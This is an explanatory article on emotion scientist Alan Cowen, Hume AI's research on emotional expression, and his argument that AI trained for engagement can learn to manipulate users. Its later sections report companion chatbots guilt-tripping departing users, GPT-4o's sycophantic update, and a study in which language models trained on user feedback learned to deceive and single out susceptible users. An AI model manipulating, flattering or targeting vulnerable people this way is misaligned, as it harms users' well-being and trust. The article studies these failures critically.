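# Alan Cowen on empathic AI and the risk of emotional manipulation

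## Cowen's career and his science of emotional expression

Alan Cowen is an emotion scientist and the former chief executive of Hume AI, a voice AI company. He is known for arguing that AI trained to hold people's attention can learn to exploit their emotions. His proposed remedy is to have AI read emotional expression so that developers can train it to improve human well-being. He uses the term "empathic AI" for any technology explicitly designed to respond to cues of emotion.

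Cowen earned his doctorate in psychology at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2019, advised by the emotion researcher Dacher Keltner. In *Semantic Spaces, Big Data, and AI in Emotion Science*, he recalls that he came to the subject as a sceptical data scientist and found researchers with different theories reading the same data in radically different ways. He thought the data were too small and too constrained to decide between the theories. Technology companies noticed his early papers. Some wanted voice assistants that could detect frustration, and others wanted defences against bullying on social media. While still a graduate student, he began working part-time at Google, where he helped establish research on affective computing, the branch of computer science that deals with emotion. He told the podcast host Brett in *Empathy in AI* that he had meant to become a professor, but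 the pandemic halted academic job searches and he stayed at Google longer than planned.

He left in 2021 to start Hume AI, named after David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who held that reason serves the passions. According to Contrary Research, which profiles technology companies for investors, Hume AI was founded in March 2021 and raised $50 million in March 2024. That same month, the company released its Empathic Voice Interface, a conversational system that responds to tone of voice as well as words. Hume AI also funded the Hume Initiative, a nonprofit that published ethical guidelines for empathic AI in 2022.

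On 22 January 2026 Wired reported that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had signed a licensing agreement with Hume AI and would hire Cowen and several of its top engineers. They were to help Google build voice and emotion technology into its most advanced models, according to the summary in PYMNTS's *Google Recruits Hume CEO Alan Cowen to Bolster Voice AI Efforts*. Andrew Ettinger, an investor and executive, took over as Hume AI's chief executive. eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026) groups the arrangement with other deals in which a large company hires a startup's leaders and licenses its technology without buying the firm, which avoids the regulatory oversight a takeover would bring. Hume AI now describes its business as data and evaluation for other companies' voice AI.

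Cowen made much of his public case for empathic AI while running a company that sold the measurements he recommended, so the underlying science deserves a close look. He published a good part of that science before the company existed.

### Expression and feeling

Cowen distinguishes emotional expression, which a person shows in face, voice or words, from feeling, which only that person can access directly. He told Brett that emotions are internal and subjective, so no one can measure them directly, but that software can measure a laugh, a facial movement or the tune and rhythm of speech. To infer feeling from expression, someone must also link those measurements to self-reports or health outcomes within a particular setting.

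That further step can go wrong in many ways. In his dissertation, *Mapping the passions*, Cowen (2019) considers a person who blushes and smiles awkwardly. An observer might see embarrassment, or might take the blush as a sign that the conversation has become uncomfortable, an offer to make amends, or a show of lower rank. So when a thousand raters label a face "embarrassment", they establish what the face conveys to them, but the person in the picture may have felt something else. In some of Cowen's studies, people report what they themselves feel, and in others they report what they see or hear in someone else. The tallies of emotions from the two kinds of study therefore measure different things, though Cowen and his company often set them side by side.

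### What six emotions leave out

The view that Cowen wants to replace goes back to 1964, when the psychologist Paul Ekman travelled to New Guinea with photographs of faces posing anger, disgust, fear, sadness, surprise and happiness. He told highland villagers short stories that fitted each emotion and asked them to pick the matching face from three photographs. They chose the face he predicted 80% to 90% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. This work grew into basic emotion theory, the view that a few emotions, often six, each have a characteristic expression that people everywhere recognize.

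Cowen credits Ekman with launching the modern science of emotion and notes that Ekman never said six categories exhaust human expression. He objects that later researchers sorted whatever they observed into those six categories, expected each emotion to follow from a fixed kind of event, and looked for it in one fixed arrangement of facial muscles. When that arrangement did not appear, some concluded that faces reveal little. One team, for example, observed that winning a judo match does not reliably produce a smile, and took this as evidence against using facial expressions to diagnose emotion. Cowen answers that winners raise their arms, clench their fists and expand their chests, which observers recognize as triumph with or without a smile.

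He also thinks that single-word labels make people seem to disagree more than they do. If a viewer in one country sees a face as 55% angry and 45% sad, and a viewer in another sees it as 45% angry and 55% sad, they agree almost completely. But if each has to choose one word, the first will say "angry" and the second "sad."

Psychologists who doubt the six categories have often preferred an even simpler model with two dimensions, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a state is) and arousal (how calm or excited it is). Cowen estimates in the dissertation that neither the six categories nor the two dimensions capture more than 30% of the variance in the emotions that people reliably report or recognize. Hume AI later used "the 30% problem" as a slogan for this.

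A meta-analysis of laboratory studies found an average correlation of about 0.32 between facial expressions and reported emotions when researchers sorted both into six categories. Critics could take so low a number as evidence that faces are a poor guide to emotion. Cowen replies that if a measuring scheme misses 70% of the variation in expression and 70% of the variation in experience, 0.32 may be close to the highest correlation anyone could get with it. This is a fair point about the evidence against faces, but it doesn't by itself show that a richer scheme would produce a strong correlation. Showing that required building a richer scheme and testing it.

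### How to map a semantic space

In semantic space theory, which Cowen developed with Keltner, each emotional state is a point in a space of many dimensions, and researchers infer the shape of that space from data. In *Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion*, Cowen and Keltner (2018) separate three issues that older debates conflated. Dimensionality is the number of distinct kinds of emotion needed to account for people's responses. Structure, which Cowen elsewhere calls distribution, is how states are arranged along those dimensions, whether they form tight clusters or shade into each other along gradients. Conceptualization concerns which concepts best describe the space, specific ones such as "awe" or general ones such as valence.

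Cowen and Keltner introduced the method in *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients* (2017). They collected 2,185 videos from the internet, most of them a few seconds long and chosen to provoke as many different reactions as possible. They then asked 853 English-speaking Americans how the clips made them feel. Some participants ticked whichever of 34 emotion categories applied. Others described the feeling in their own words, or rated it from 1 to 9 on 14 general scales that included valence, arousal and dominance. In the category format, 9 to 17 people judged each clip, according to *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, which reuses the data.

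Cowen and Keltner next counted the dimensions in the category judgments. They put the judgments from half of the raters into a matrix X, with a row for each video and a column for each emotion, and those from the other half into a matrix Y. They then used canonical correlation analysis, which finds sets of weights, a and b, that maximize the correlation between Xa and Yb, and then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A pattern counted as a dimension if it correlated reliably across the two halves, including when the analysis was applied to held-out raters. Cowen and Keltner preferred this method to the more usual factor analysis because factor analysis searches for items that rise and fall together. If certain clips made people report only anger, anger would have no partner among the other items, and factor analysis could discard it as noise however firmly the raters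 agreed.

They needed at least 27 dimensions. They projected the videos onto a flat map that keeps similar clips close together, and found few sharp borders between emotions. Anxiety shades into fear, fear into horror and horror into disgust, while another path runs from calmness through aesthetic appreciation to awe. Finally, they tested whether they could recover one set of ratings from the other. They could largely recover the 14 general scales from the 34 categories, but much less of the categories from the scales. A clip's ratings on valence, arousal and the other scales are therefore not enough to tell whether people will report awe.

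Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, and her colleagues objected in a published commentary that canonical correlation analysis tends to confirm the categories a researcher starts with. Cowen and Keltner answered that the method is a tool for discovery because it does not fix the number of dimensions in advance. Both sides have a point. The algorithm could have returned six dimensions, or two. But the participants who ticked boxes chose from 34 emotions, and the researchers had found the clips by searching for phrases related to those same emotions. A later review, *Investigating the Structure of Emotion*, uses Cowen's work as a case study of how choices of method lead to widely different counts. Twenty-seven is best taken as the number of labels, out of 34, that carried separate and repeatable information about these clips. Cowen calls it a lower bound, because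 other material might evoke other emotions. The finding that two scales cannot replace the categories depends much less on the exact count.

### Voices and music

The video study included only Americans and measured only what they felt. Cowen and his collaborators applied the same procedure to sounds. To study vocal bursts (non-word sounds such as laughs, sighs and screams), they recorded 56 actors imagining emotional situations and assembled 2,032 clips. More than 1,000 American listeners judged the clips, and describing their judgments took at least 24 dimensions. As with the videos, the emotions blended gradually into one another, although theorists had expected sharp boundaries.

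Speech prosody is the tune, rhythm and timbre of speech, apart from the words. To isolate it, the researchers used 2,519 recordings in which 100 actors from five countries spoke the same words with different emotions in mind. They played the recordings to 1,969 listeners in the United States and 376 in India, who chose among 30 emotion categories or rated the speech on 23 general scales. To find patterns that held in both countries, the researchers looked for combinations of ratings that varied together in the two sets of answers. They found 12 shared kinds of emotion, compared with 14 that listeners could reliably pick out within a country.

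The music study again asked people what they felt. Participants contributed music that evoked particular emotions in them, and the researchers gathered 2,168 samples, including 327 of modern and traditional Chinese music used to check the first results. In all, 1,591 American and more than 1,250 Chinese listeners reported what the samples made them feel. Thirteen kinds of emotion, again out of 14, were shared by listeners in both countries.

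Cowen thinks the two-country studies also bear on the dispute over valence. If people first judged how pleasant and intense an expression was, and only then chose a culturally specific word, their judgments of valence should be more similar across cultures than their use of words such as "desire" or "fear". He reports instead that the specific categories showed the most reliable similarities. This is a good test, and its result counts against the simpler theory. However, the speakers and most of the vocalizers were actors, so the recordings show that a voice can convey a dozen or two dozen meanings to a listener, but not how often people sound like that in ordinary conversation.

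### Sixteen expressions in six million videos

To study facial expressions in daily life, Cowen needed more footage than people could watch, and Google could process it. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2020), published in Nature, Cowen, Keltner and co-authors at Google analysed 6 million public videos from 144 countries. It remains Cowen's best-known paper.

The researchers first had to train a neural network to label facial expressions. According to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*, English-speaking raters in India watched 186,744 YouTube clips, each one to three seconds long, and supplied 273,599 ratings. *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* (Cowen and Prasad, 2021) explains that the raters got no training or definitions because the team wanted to know how an average person perceives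 an expression. The network extracted features from the face in every frame and tracked how they changed over the clip. Of the 28 categories in the rating task, the researchers kept the 16 on which the network did best.

A separate network then sorted 3 million videos that people had filmed on mobile phones into 653 contexts, such as weddings, weight lifting and fireworks. Comparing the two sets of labels, the researchers found that expressions raters associate with awe occurred more often in videos with fireworks, those associated with amusement in videos with practical jokes, and those associated with triumph in videos with sporting events. But the network's input included people's faces, so it might have labeled something a practical joke because people were laughing. The team therefore repeated the analysis on another 3 million videos, with a network that assigned 1,953 contexts using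 only titles and descriptions. The associations were similar, if slightly weaker.

For each of 12 world regions, the researchers computed how strongly each expression was associated with each context, then correlated the resulting patterns between regions. By this measure, 70% of the associations in each region were shared across the world and up to 30% varied. Neighbouring regions were usually more alike than distant ones. The 70% figure describes patterns across millions of videos, so it doesn't measure how often an observer interprets a particular smile correctly.

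The researchers also did not measure anyone's feelings. "We don't know what somebody's feeling based on their facial muscle movements," Cowen told Scientific American. He added that the same expression at a sporting event might go with a more positive experience in one culture than in another. Barrett, who wrote a commentary on the paper, pointed out that all the raters came from one culture and chose from a list of emotion words.

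Cowen's best evidence on the link between faces and feelings comes from another experiment, which he and his collaborators ran largely in North America, Europe and Japan. They filmed 45,231 reactions to the 2,185 videos from the 2017 study and asked participants what they felt. Cowen reports that facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of experience. His argument about the 0.32 correlation called for a richer test of this kind, but the design limits what it can show. According to *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, the researchers asked participants to use their faces expressively and to react so that others could understand their feelings. They added this request after some people in pilot runs said they had held back. People who are trying to show what they feel are easier to read than people who hold back, and a product used outside the laboratory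 would have to read the latter.

### Training data without the sunglasses

The network that Cowen helped to build at Google labelled anyone in sunglasses as expressing pride. It did so because human raters, for some reason, see people in sunglasses as proud, and a model trained to predict ratings will pick up any cue that helps it predict them. In *Hume AI with Alan Cowen* (2022), an interview for Giant Robots Smashing Into Other Giant Robots, he said that raters also expect triumph or disappointment when they see sports clothes, and that gender, age and ethnicity affect their judgments. The Google team had to discard many of the network's outputs, and Cowen estimated that the rest captured only about half of the information people take from an expression.

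Many older data sets consisted of people posing Ekman's six expressions, well lit and facing the camera, and models trained on them did poorly on ordinary faces. Scraping more clips from the internet would add variety but keep the same biases. Cowen's solution at Hume AI was to model data collection on a controlled experiment. The company recruited participants around the world, gave each of them a random selection of tasks or of evocative images, videos or music, and asked them what they were feeling or expressing.

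When participants are randomly assigned a funny or frightening clip, young and old people are equally likely to see either, so a model gains much less by predicting amusement from a person's age. The same holds for gender, ethnicity and clothing. Developers can also leave human judgment out of the target by training the model to predict which stimulus the person was looking at. Seven months after he started the company, Cowen said it had collected 3 million judgments, some by participants and some by observers, of 1.5 million expressions.

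The fullest public account of one such experiment is in a later paper from the company, *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (Brooks, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which Cowen co-authored. The researchers showed random subsets of 4,659 photographs of natural expressions to 5,833 people in China, Ethiopia, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela, who imitated each face in front of a webcam and rated its meaning on 48 terms for emotions and mental states. This produced 423,193 imitations. Another 7,957 people then rated the imitations from their own country without seeing the originals.

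The researchers trained a network to take an imitation and predict the average ratings for the original photograph. Suppose the original shows a man in sunglasses, and people rate him as proud. The imitations come from random men and women in their own rooms, most of them presumably without sunglasses. They share only the facial movement with the original, so the network cannot rely on the sunglasses. The bias can still inflate the ratings for that photograph, but ratings from people who saw only the imitations dilute it. It has a lasting effect on what the network learns only if sunglasses tend to appear with a particular expression in the originals.

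Brooks and colleagues found 28 dimensions of facial expression with this method, with strong evidence that 21 of them were universal. They state that they were studying what faces convey to perceivers, and that the experiment was not meant to show which movements prove an underlying feeling. Participants were imitating expressions, so they could grimace without being in pain.

Random assignment also leaves one source of error, because it equalizes what people see but not how they respond. In the experiment with filmed reactions, many facial movements differed in intensity between Japan and the Western countries even when they accompanied similar experiences. Brooks and colleagues had their network predict each country's ratings separately to account for these differences. A product that applies one country's mapping from expression to emotion everywhere would wrongly classify a restrained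 display as a weak emotion.

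## How AI trained for engagement can manipulate, and Cowen's alternative

Measuring emotional expression matters to Cowen because of what he thinks goes wrong when developers leave it out. Early in his career he advised social media companies, including Facebook. He says such companies discovered that recommendation algorithms could keep people on a platform in ways that did them no good. He has made the argument piecemeal, in interviews and posts since 2022. Put in order, it runs:

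1. A developer trains an algorithm to maximize one number, such as the time people spend in an app.
2. The algorithm has plenty of data on what people do, but no representation of what they like or what harms them.
3. Making the app better would raise the number. Outrage, insecurity and addiction would raise it too, and are sometimes easier to bring about.
4. Training reinforces whatever raises the number, so the algorithm can end up manipulating people although nobody intended it.
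5. A more capable algorithm finds more of these methods and gets around safeguards more easily.

Cowen gave his fullest version of the argument in his 2023 interview with Brett. His simplest examples were clickbait, which gets clicks by misdescribing the linked page, and software that keeps people with addictions engaged by showing them things related to the addiction. He also named *Human Compatible*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as one of the books that had clarified his thinking. Russell argues that a machine with a fixed objective will sacrifice whatever the objective leaves out, and that machines should instead infer people's wants from their behaviour. Cowen adds that much of the behaviour worth learning from is emotional.

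Cowen described a subtler case in an April 2022 interview with Giant Robots Smashing Into Other Giant Robots. Someone taps a notification, and the app shows them an unrelated, provocative comment thread because that tends to keep people in the app. Cowen thinks it is worse if the algorithm can detect that the person is easy to provoke at that moment, perhaps because it is late and their food order has been cancelled. The emotional cues he wants AI to read could therefore also make manipulation more precise.

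In the same interview he imagined a household robot whose owner asks for the most delicious healthy meal it can make from what is in the kitchen. The robot cooks the owner's cat, because the cat is in the kitchen and its meat is lean. The example illustrates step 2, the missing representation of what people care about, rather than manipulation. The owner never thought to forbid cooking the cat, but a robot that had learned from everyday reactions that the cat makes its owner happy would not need that instruction.

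By 2023, Cowen's main example was a chatbot that an ad-funded company trains to keep people talking, and that learns to prey on users' low self-esteem or depression. He told Brett that this kind of accident had become pressing sooner than he expected. In April 2024, in Every's *He Built an AI Model That Can Decode Your Emotions*, he warned that AI characters optimized for engagement could manipulate users into inappropriate sympathy for them.

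Cowen does not think engagement is always a bad measure. In 2022 he said that the objectives companies used had by and large been good proxies for well-being, since people often spend time on things because they value them. But he worried that companies don't know how an algorithm gets people to stay. He was more critical on 29 October 2025, when he said that optimizing for engagement would be a problem in most applications, according to TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 843 transcript* (2025). The transcript is machine-made and may not match his exact words.

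He has also warned about deliberate manipulation. In 2023 he imagined a scammer running a million copies of a model that sounds perfectly human, phoning every elderly person in the United States at once and using emotional manipulation to get their credit card details. Cowen's remedy, a better training objective, is for companies that want to avoid harming their users. It would not prevent this scam, because the scammer chooses the objective.

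### Evidence from companion apps and chatbots

Cowen's interviews include examples but no measurements. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, reply when a user says goodbye. Across 1,200 farewells on six popular apps, roughly four in ten replies used a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting that they would miss something. In controlled chats with 3,300 American adults, the same tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The increase came from curiosity and anger, with no sign of greater enjoyment.

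This strongly supports step 3, the claim that manipulation raises the number. It supports step 4 less strongly, because an audit of replies cannot show whether training on engagement produced them or developers wrote clingy characters on purpose. One of the six apps, a wellness app called Flourish, used none of the tactics, so a companion chatbot can do without them. The tactics also made people more inclined to abandon the app. A company that tracked whether customers were still there months later might therefore notice a problem with tactics that a company counting minutes would reward.

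Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a longer study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks, by text or with one of two voices, and to have different kinds of conversation. Voice at first seemed to leave people less lonely than text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. In every group, people who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with others.

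That pattern counts against treating minutes of use as a sign that a chatbot is good for people. But participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. The study doesn't show that the extra time made anyone lonely, and it didn't compare a chatbot trained for engagement with one trained for something else.

### Emotional cues as feedback

Cowen's alternative is to change what the algorithm maximizes. In the 2022 interview, he described a digital assistant that detects frustration in a user's voice and changes its answer. Developers then use the frustration as an error signal, adjusting the neural network to make that answer less likely. In *Can AI Teach Itself to Improve Our Well-Being?*, from the same year, Cowen applied the idea to social media, where a feed could treat anger as a sign that something is wrong rather than as success in getting attention.

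Cowen told Brett that, besides expressions, developers should use slower measures as feedback, including educational outcomes, suicide rates and mortality. Once they knew which expressions went with good outcomes in their setting, they would compare versions of a product on those measures and then train on them directly. Hume AI's documentation gives the example of an AI tutor, which developers could fine-tune on whichever expressions predict a student's performance and well-being.

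Cowen also wants AI systems to put well-being above their other goals. A company may still ask its chatbot to sell something, but the chatbot should drop the sale if it detects a conflict with the customer's well-being. He thinks developers have to train for this priority from the start and continue after release. He considers blocking dangerous content insufficient because a sufficiently capable system could evade the filters, much as a clever psychopath avoids setting off alarms.

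Developers usually teach a chatbot what people want through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paid raters compare replies, a second model learns to predict which replies they prefer, and developers train the chatbot to score well with that model. Cowen told Brett that this was "a good start" and had got further than he would have guessed. But he objected that one group of raters, judging replies in a narrow range of contexts, cannot represent every user, and said a system should learn from how each person reacts to it. He was blunter in 2024, when Hume AI's *Hume Raises $50M Series B and Releases New Empathic Voice Interface* quoted him calling human ratings superficial and error-prone and proposing that AI learn from "proxies of human happiness".

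But the exchange loses the rater's outside view. A rater reading the conversation may notice that the chatbot is flattering someone, while the person being flattered is less able to notice and may sound delighted.

Paris Martineau, a co-host of Intelligent Machines, raised a more basic objection in October 2025, asking Cowen whether software that reads a user's emotional state and crafts its replies to produce a certain response is manipulative by definition, however noble the purpose. Cowen answered that manipulation and personalization differ only in their end goal. He said nobody would accuse another person of manipulating them by wanting them to be happy.

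People do accuse those who mean well of manipulation, however. A woman who lies to her brother to get him to leave a bad job may want only his happiness, and he can still object to the lie. Cowen's answer does fit the kind of manipulation that most concerns him, in which the user loses and someone else gains. But under his answer, whether influence is manipulative depends entirely on the objective, so a mistake in measuring well-being would turn what he calls personalization into manipulation.

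### When pleasure is the target

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a friend stopped answering her messages after they argued. Before the conversation, she would rate her well-being 6 out of 10. The chatbot could hint that the friend is talking about her behind her back and offer to go through their old messages for clues. It could assure her that she did nothing wrong and deserves better friends. Or it could point out that her last message to the friend was harsh and help her write a short apology. The scores below are invented.

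| Reply | Minutes of use | Signs of pleasure at once (0–10) | Well-being a week later (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stir up suspicion | 40 | 3 | 4 |
| Flatter | 15 | 9 | 5 |
| Help her apologize | 6 | 4 | 7 |

A system trained to maximise minutes of use stirs up suspicion, and one trained on signs of pleasure flatters her. Only training on the score a week later rewards the apology. Training on expressed pleasure instead of engagement therefore removes one kind of manipulation but rewards another, because pleasure is also a proxy that a system can learn to game.

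Averaging the two emotional measures with equal weights still favors flattery, which scores 7 against 5.5 for the apology. If pleasure has weight *w* and later well-being has weight 1 − *w*, the apology scores higher only when 7 − 3*w* > 5 + 4*w*, so pleasure must have less than two-sevenths of the weight, or about 29%. Cowen's idea of an override works better here. If the system first rules out any reply expected to leave her below her starting score of 6, only the apology remains, however pleasant the flattery would have been.

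The flattery problem appeared in a real product on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with users instead of helping them. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Tests with users had looked good before the release, although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The episode fits step 4, harm that nobody intended, but the signal behind it was users' approval rather than the time they spent using the product.

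*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants. Those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Optimising for engagement or approval would therefore have favoured the sycophantic model, even though it made people less willing to make amends.

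The most direct evidence on step 4 is a training experiment. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win positive feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. This complicates Cowen's proposal that AI should adapt to each user's reactions, because a system that learns how each user responds can also learn who is easy to manipulate. However, the users were simulated, and the models were trained only on their feedback, with no later check on how the users were doing.

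Cowen's alternative would include a later check on users' well-being. When the Intelligent Machines host Leo Laporte asked whether sycophancy comes from training AI to please people, Cowen replied that it comes from optimizing signals that are "too shallow", and that his company was trying to add depth. He also argued that someone who falls in love with a chatbot and isolates themselves will be worse off in the long run, so a system trained on long-term well-being should encourage them to form real relationships. Asked whether this approach would fix sycophancy, he said only that he hoped so.

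Well-being data is harder to collect than usage data, because a company can count minutes automatically but has to ask people about their well-being. Suppose well-being scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and a new version of a chatbot raises the average by 0.1. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 6,300 people on each version to answer questions a week later.

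Cowen acknowledged on the podcast that long-term data are hard to collect. As a substitute, his company played conversations to outside listeners, with permission and in controlled settings, and asked whether each one had been good for the person in it. He said that people are pretty good at judging this and usually react badly to someone falling in love with a chatbot, but he gave no figures.

This uses human raters again but asks them a better question. Listeners are more detached than the user, so they would probably catch the reply that stirs up suspicion. But they can't know how the friendship turned out. If they mistook the flattery for kindness and predicted a score of 8 a week later, the flattering reply would pass the override and be chosen. Checking their predictions against what later happened to the users would show how often they make this mistake.

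### What Hume AI built

The company's main attempt to put these ideas into a product was the Empathic Voice Interface, or EVI, which it announced with its funding round on 27 March 2024. Hume AI's *Empathic Voice Interface FAQ* describes how EVI works when a developer connects an outside language model. EVI transcribes what the user says, while a second model scores the tone of voice for dozens of expressions, such as amusement. EVI sends the words and the scores, written as text, to the language model, which writes a reply. Hume AI's own model then speaks the reply in a tone that takes account of the conversation so far. It might sound apologetic if the user is frustrated, or sympathetic if they are sad.

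Each score estimates how likely human observers are to hear a given emotion in the voice, not whether the user feels it. EVI also uses tone of voice to detect when someone has finished speaking.

All of this concerns how EVI responds during a conversation, and a system can respond sensitively to frustration whatever its developers trained it to maximize. Hume AI made a separate claim about training in *Introducing Hume’s Empathic Voice Interface (EVI) API* (2024), which lists a feature called "Aligned with well-being". The company explains this as training on human reactions "to optimize for positive expressions like happiness and satisfaction". By Cowen's later standard, such expressions are a shallow signal. They correspond to the pleasure column in the table, where flattery does best.

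The claim was limited further when another company's language model wrote the reply, because Hume AI controlled the voice but had not trained the model that chose the words. EVI 4-mini, released in October 2025, could not run without an outside model. By then, Hume AI's *Speech-to-Speech (EVI)* no longer included the well-being entry in its list of empathic features. On another page of its documentation, the company suggested using EVI in digital assistants to "reduce user frustration or improve engagement".

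The published tests measured other things. In *Introducing EVI 3* (May 2025), Cowen reported a blind comparison between EVI 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants talked to each system for one to three minutes and were told to get it to say something interesting. They then rated it for amusement, audio quality, empathy, expressiveness, naturalness, response speed and handling of interruptions. EVI 3 scored higher on all seven.

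In another test, participants asked the same question while acting out one of nine emotions, and EVI 3 identified eight of the nine better than GPT-4o. In a third test, participants asked for 30 emotions and speaking styles, such as "sad" and "pirate", and EVI 3 outperformed GPT-4o and two other models.

These results suggest that EVI 3 was pleasant to talk to for three minutes and could listen and act well. None of the tests measured participants' well-being afterwards, so they can't show whether EVI 3 improved it. Hume AI later announced that it would close the service and end access on 13 November 2026.

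## The Hume Initiative's guidelines and their enforcement

In 2022, the nonprofit Hume Initiative published guidelines on which uses of emotional data are acceptable and how to tell whether a product benefits people. Cowen conceived the Initiative and Hume AI together and led both, as the Initiative's executive director and the company's chief executive. In April 2022 he said on the podcast Giant Robots Smashing Into Other Giant Robots that Hume AI was the Initiative's only supporter.

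An ethics committee of 11 people developed the guidelines. According to The Hume Initiative's *An initiative to steer the future of AI*, the committee's members included Cowen; Taniya Mishra, who had directed AI research at the emotion-recognition company Affectiva; and Danielle Krettek-Cobb, who founded Google's Empathy Lab. The committee also included a privacy lawyer, a scholar of health law, several computer scientists, and Dacher Keltner, Cowen's doctoral adviser and co-author, whom Hume AI has listed as its chief scientific advisor.

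Cowen wanted rules for particular uses because he thought most AI ethics efforts stop at broad principles and never settle who decides whether a product complies. If such principles became law, a judge who knew nothing about AI or emotion science might have to decide. The public also couldn't tell whether a given use of their data was allowed. He thought the big technology companies had fairly good principles on surveillance, but that nobody had good ones on manipulation. So the Initiative listed every use of empathic AI it knew of and voted on guidelines, as Cowen explained in VentureBeat's *New startup shows how emotion-detecting AI is intrinsically problematic*.

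### Six principles

The committee also adopted general principles for weighing each use. The Hume Initiative's *Guiding Principles* begins with beneficence, which permits an empathic technology only if it adds substantially more to the well-being of individuals and society than it takes away. The Initiative derives its other five principles from this one.

Emotional primacy, the principle that deals with manipulation, requires empathic technology to serve people's emotional well-being rather than treat emotion as a means to an end. An algorithm that takes in people's emotional behaviour must therefore not optimize for a third party's objective, such as purchasing, engagement or habit formation.

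Under the principle, a shopping assistant may sell things and may detect sadness in a customer's voice. But developers may not train it to raise sales using sadness as an input, because it might learn that sad people buy more when it mentions how lonely they are. The Initiative does allow the assistant to respond to sadness by holding back an expensive offer, and it also allows AI to help people understand their own emotions.

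The principle also covers changes in how people feel. If a new version of a product makes its users laugh more or get angry less, the developers should have chosen that effect after looking at measures of well-being. The algorithm should not learn on its own to provoke anger as a means to its objective.

What counts as a third party's objective is less clear. Someone who installs a meditation app may want help forming a habit, which the company also wants for its own reasons, and the principle gives no test for such cases. The Hume Initiative's *Ethical Guidelines for Empathic AI* also applies only to empathic AI. That excludes a video feed that learns from clicks alone to make people angry, although Cowen's argument started with feeds of this kind. He told VentureBeat that search engines and social media algorithms are already forms of "emotion AI".

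The principle of scientific legitimacy requires developers to support their claims with rigorous research and to keep studying a product's effects after release. Inclusivity requires them to test whether the product works for every cultural and demographic group it affects, including neurodiverse people. Transparency entitles people to know how and why a system processes their data.

The principle of consent permits deployment only with the continuing informed consent of the people affected, and rests on the assumption that they are the best judges of whether a technology is good for them. This assumption is doubtful for flattering chatbots, because the participants who preferred the sycophantic model in Cheng and colleagues' experiments would probably have consented to more of it. Beneficence is a separate condition, so the guidelines could still rule out such a chatbot, but only if its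 developer measured the harm.

### Supported and unsupported uses

The Initiative supports a use provided that it fits the principles and developers deal with the risks. AOL's 2024 feature *Are you 80% angry and 2% sad?* reports that the supported uses include arts and culture, communication, education and health. In education, the draft VentureBeat saw required educators to use a model's output for constructive feedback, not evaluation. For example, a tutoring program could slow down when a pupil sounds confused, but a school could not lower her grade for sounding bored.

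The list of uses that the Initiative says it will never support is much shorter and consists of broad categories, including manipulation, deception, "optimizing for reduced well-being" and "unbounded" emotion AI. The examples include psychological warfare, deepfakes and "optimising for user engagement". Cowen has also mentioned mass surveillance.

The rule on engagement is stricter than Cowen's general view that engagement is often a useful proxy, but the extra caution makes sense for a system that reads emotions. The rule is in tension with Hume AI's suggestion that developers use EVI to improve engagement. The two don't strictly conflict, because a developer can raise engagement by making a better product, without training on engagement. But a customer who read both would still have trouble telling which ways of raising engagement the rule allows.

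The Initiative asks developers to contact it about any use that is on neither list. Hume AI was stricter, at least according to Cowen, who told the feature's author that developers could deploy only applications listed as supported.

### How the guidelines measure well-being

The Hume Initiative's *Measuring Well-being* defines well-being as the experience of living a good life, with comfort, health, happiness, fulfilment and as much emotional variety as the person wants. It describes every measure of well-being as imperfect, and therefore says developers should use several and check that improving one doesn't worsen another. The Initiative sorts the measures into self-reports and objective proxies, each in three tiers.

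| Tier | Self-reports | Objective proxies |
|---|---|---|
| 1: day to day | Present emotions; mental health questionnaires | Expressions in face, voice and language; harmful behaviour such as self-harm |
| 2: longer term | Emotions over the past day, week or month; life satisfaction; altruism | Physical health; progress towards goals; job loss, poverty and imprisonment; accurate beliefs |
| 3: less direct | Satisfaction with the product; repeated informed consent | Heart rate variability, sweating and pupil dilation |

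User satisfaction is in the lowest tier because people can be satisfied with something that harms them. The Initiative's example is tobacco.

Under the guidelines, developers may train a system to increase positive emotions on balance, but not by narrowing the range of emotions people feel. Many people watch horror films because they want to feel horror. Expressions also need to fit the occasion, since a triumphant shout may suit a football field but not a comedy club. The Initiative therefore considers a valence score alone often insufficient, a criticism Cowen also makes in his scientific work.

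Under the guidelines, developers should also run randomized experiments before release to distinguish correlation from cause. If an app's users are happier than other people, the reason may be that happy people are more likely to use it. In an A/B test, for example, developers give some users a new version and others the old one, then compare the two groups' well-being.

### Monitoring an app with 50,000 users

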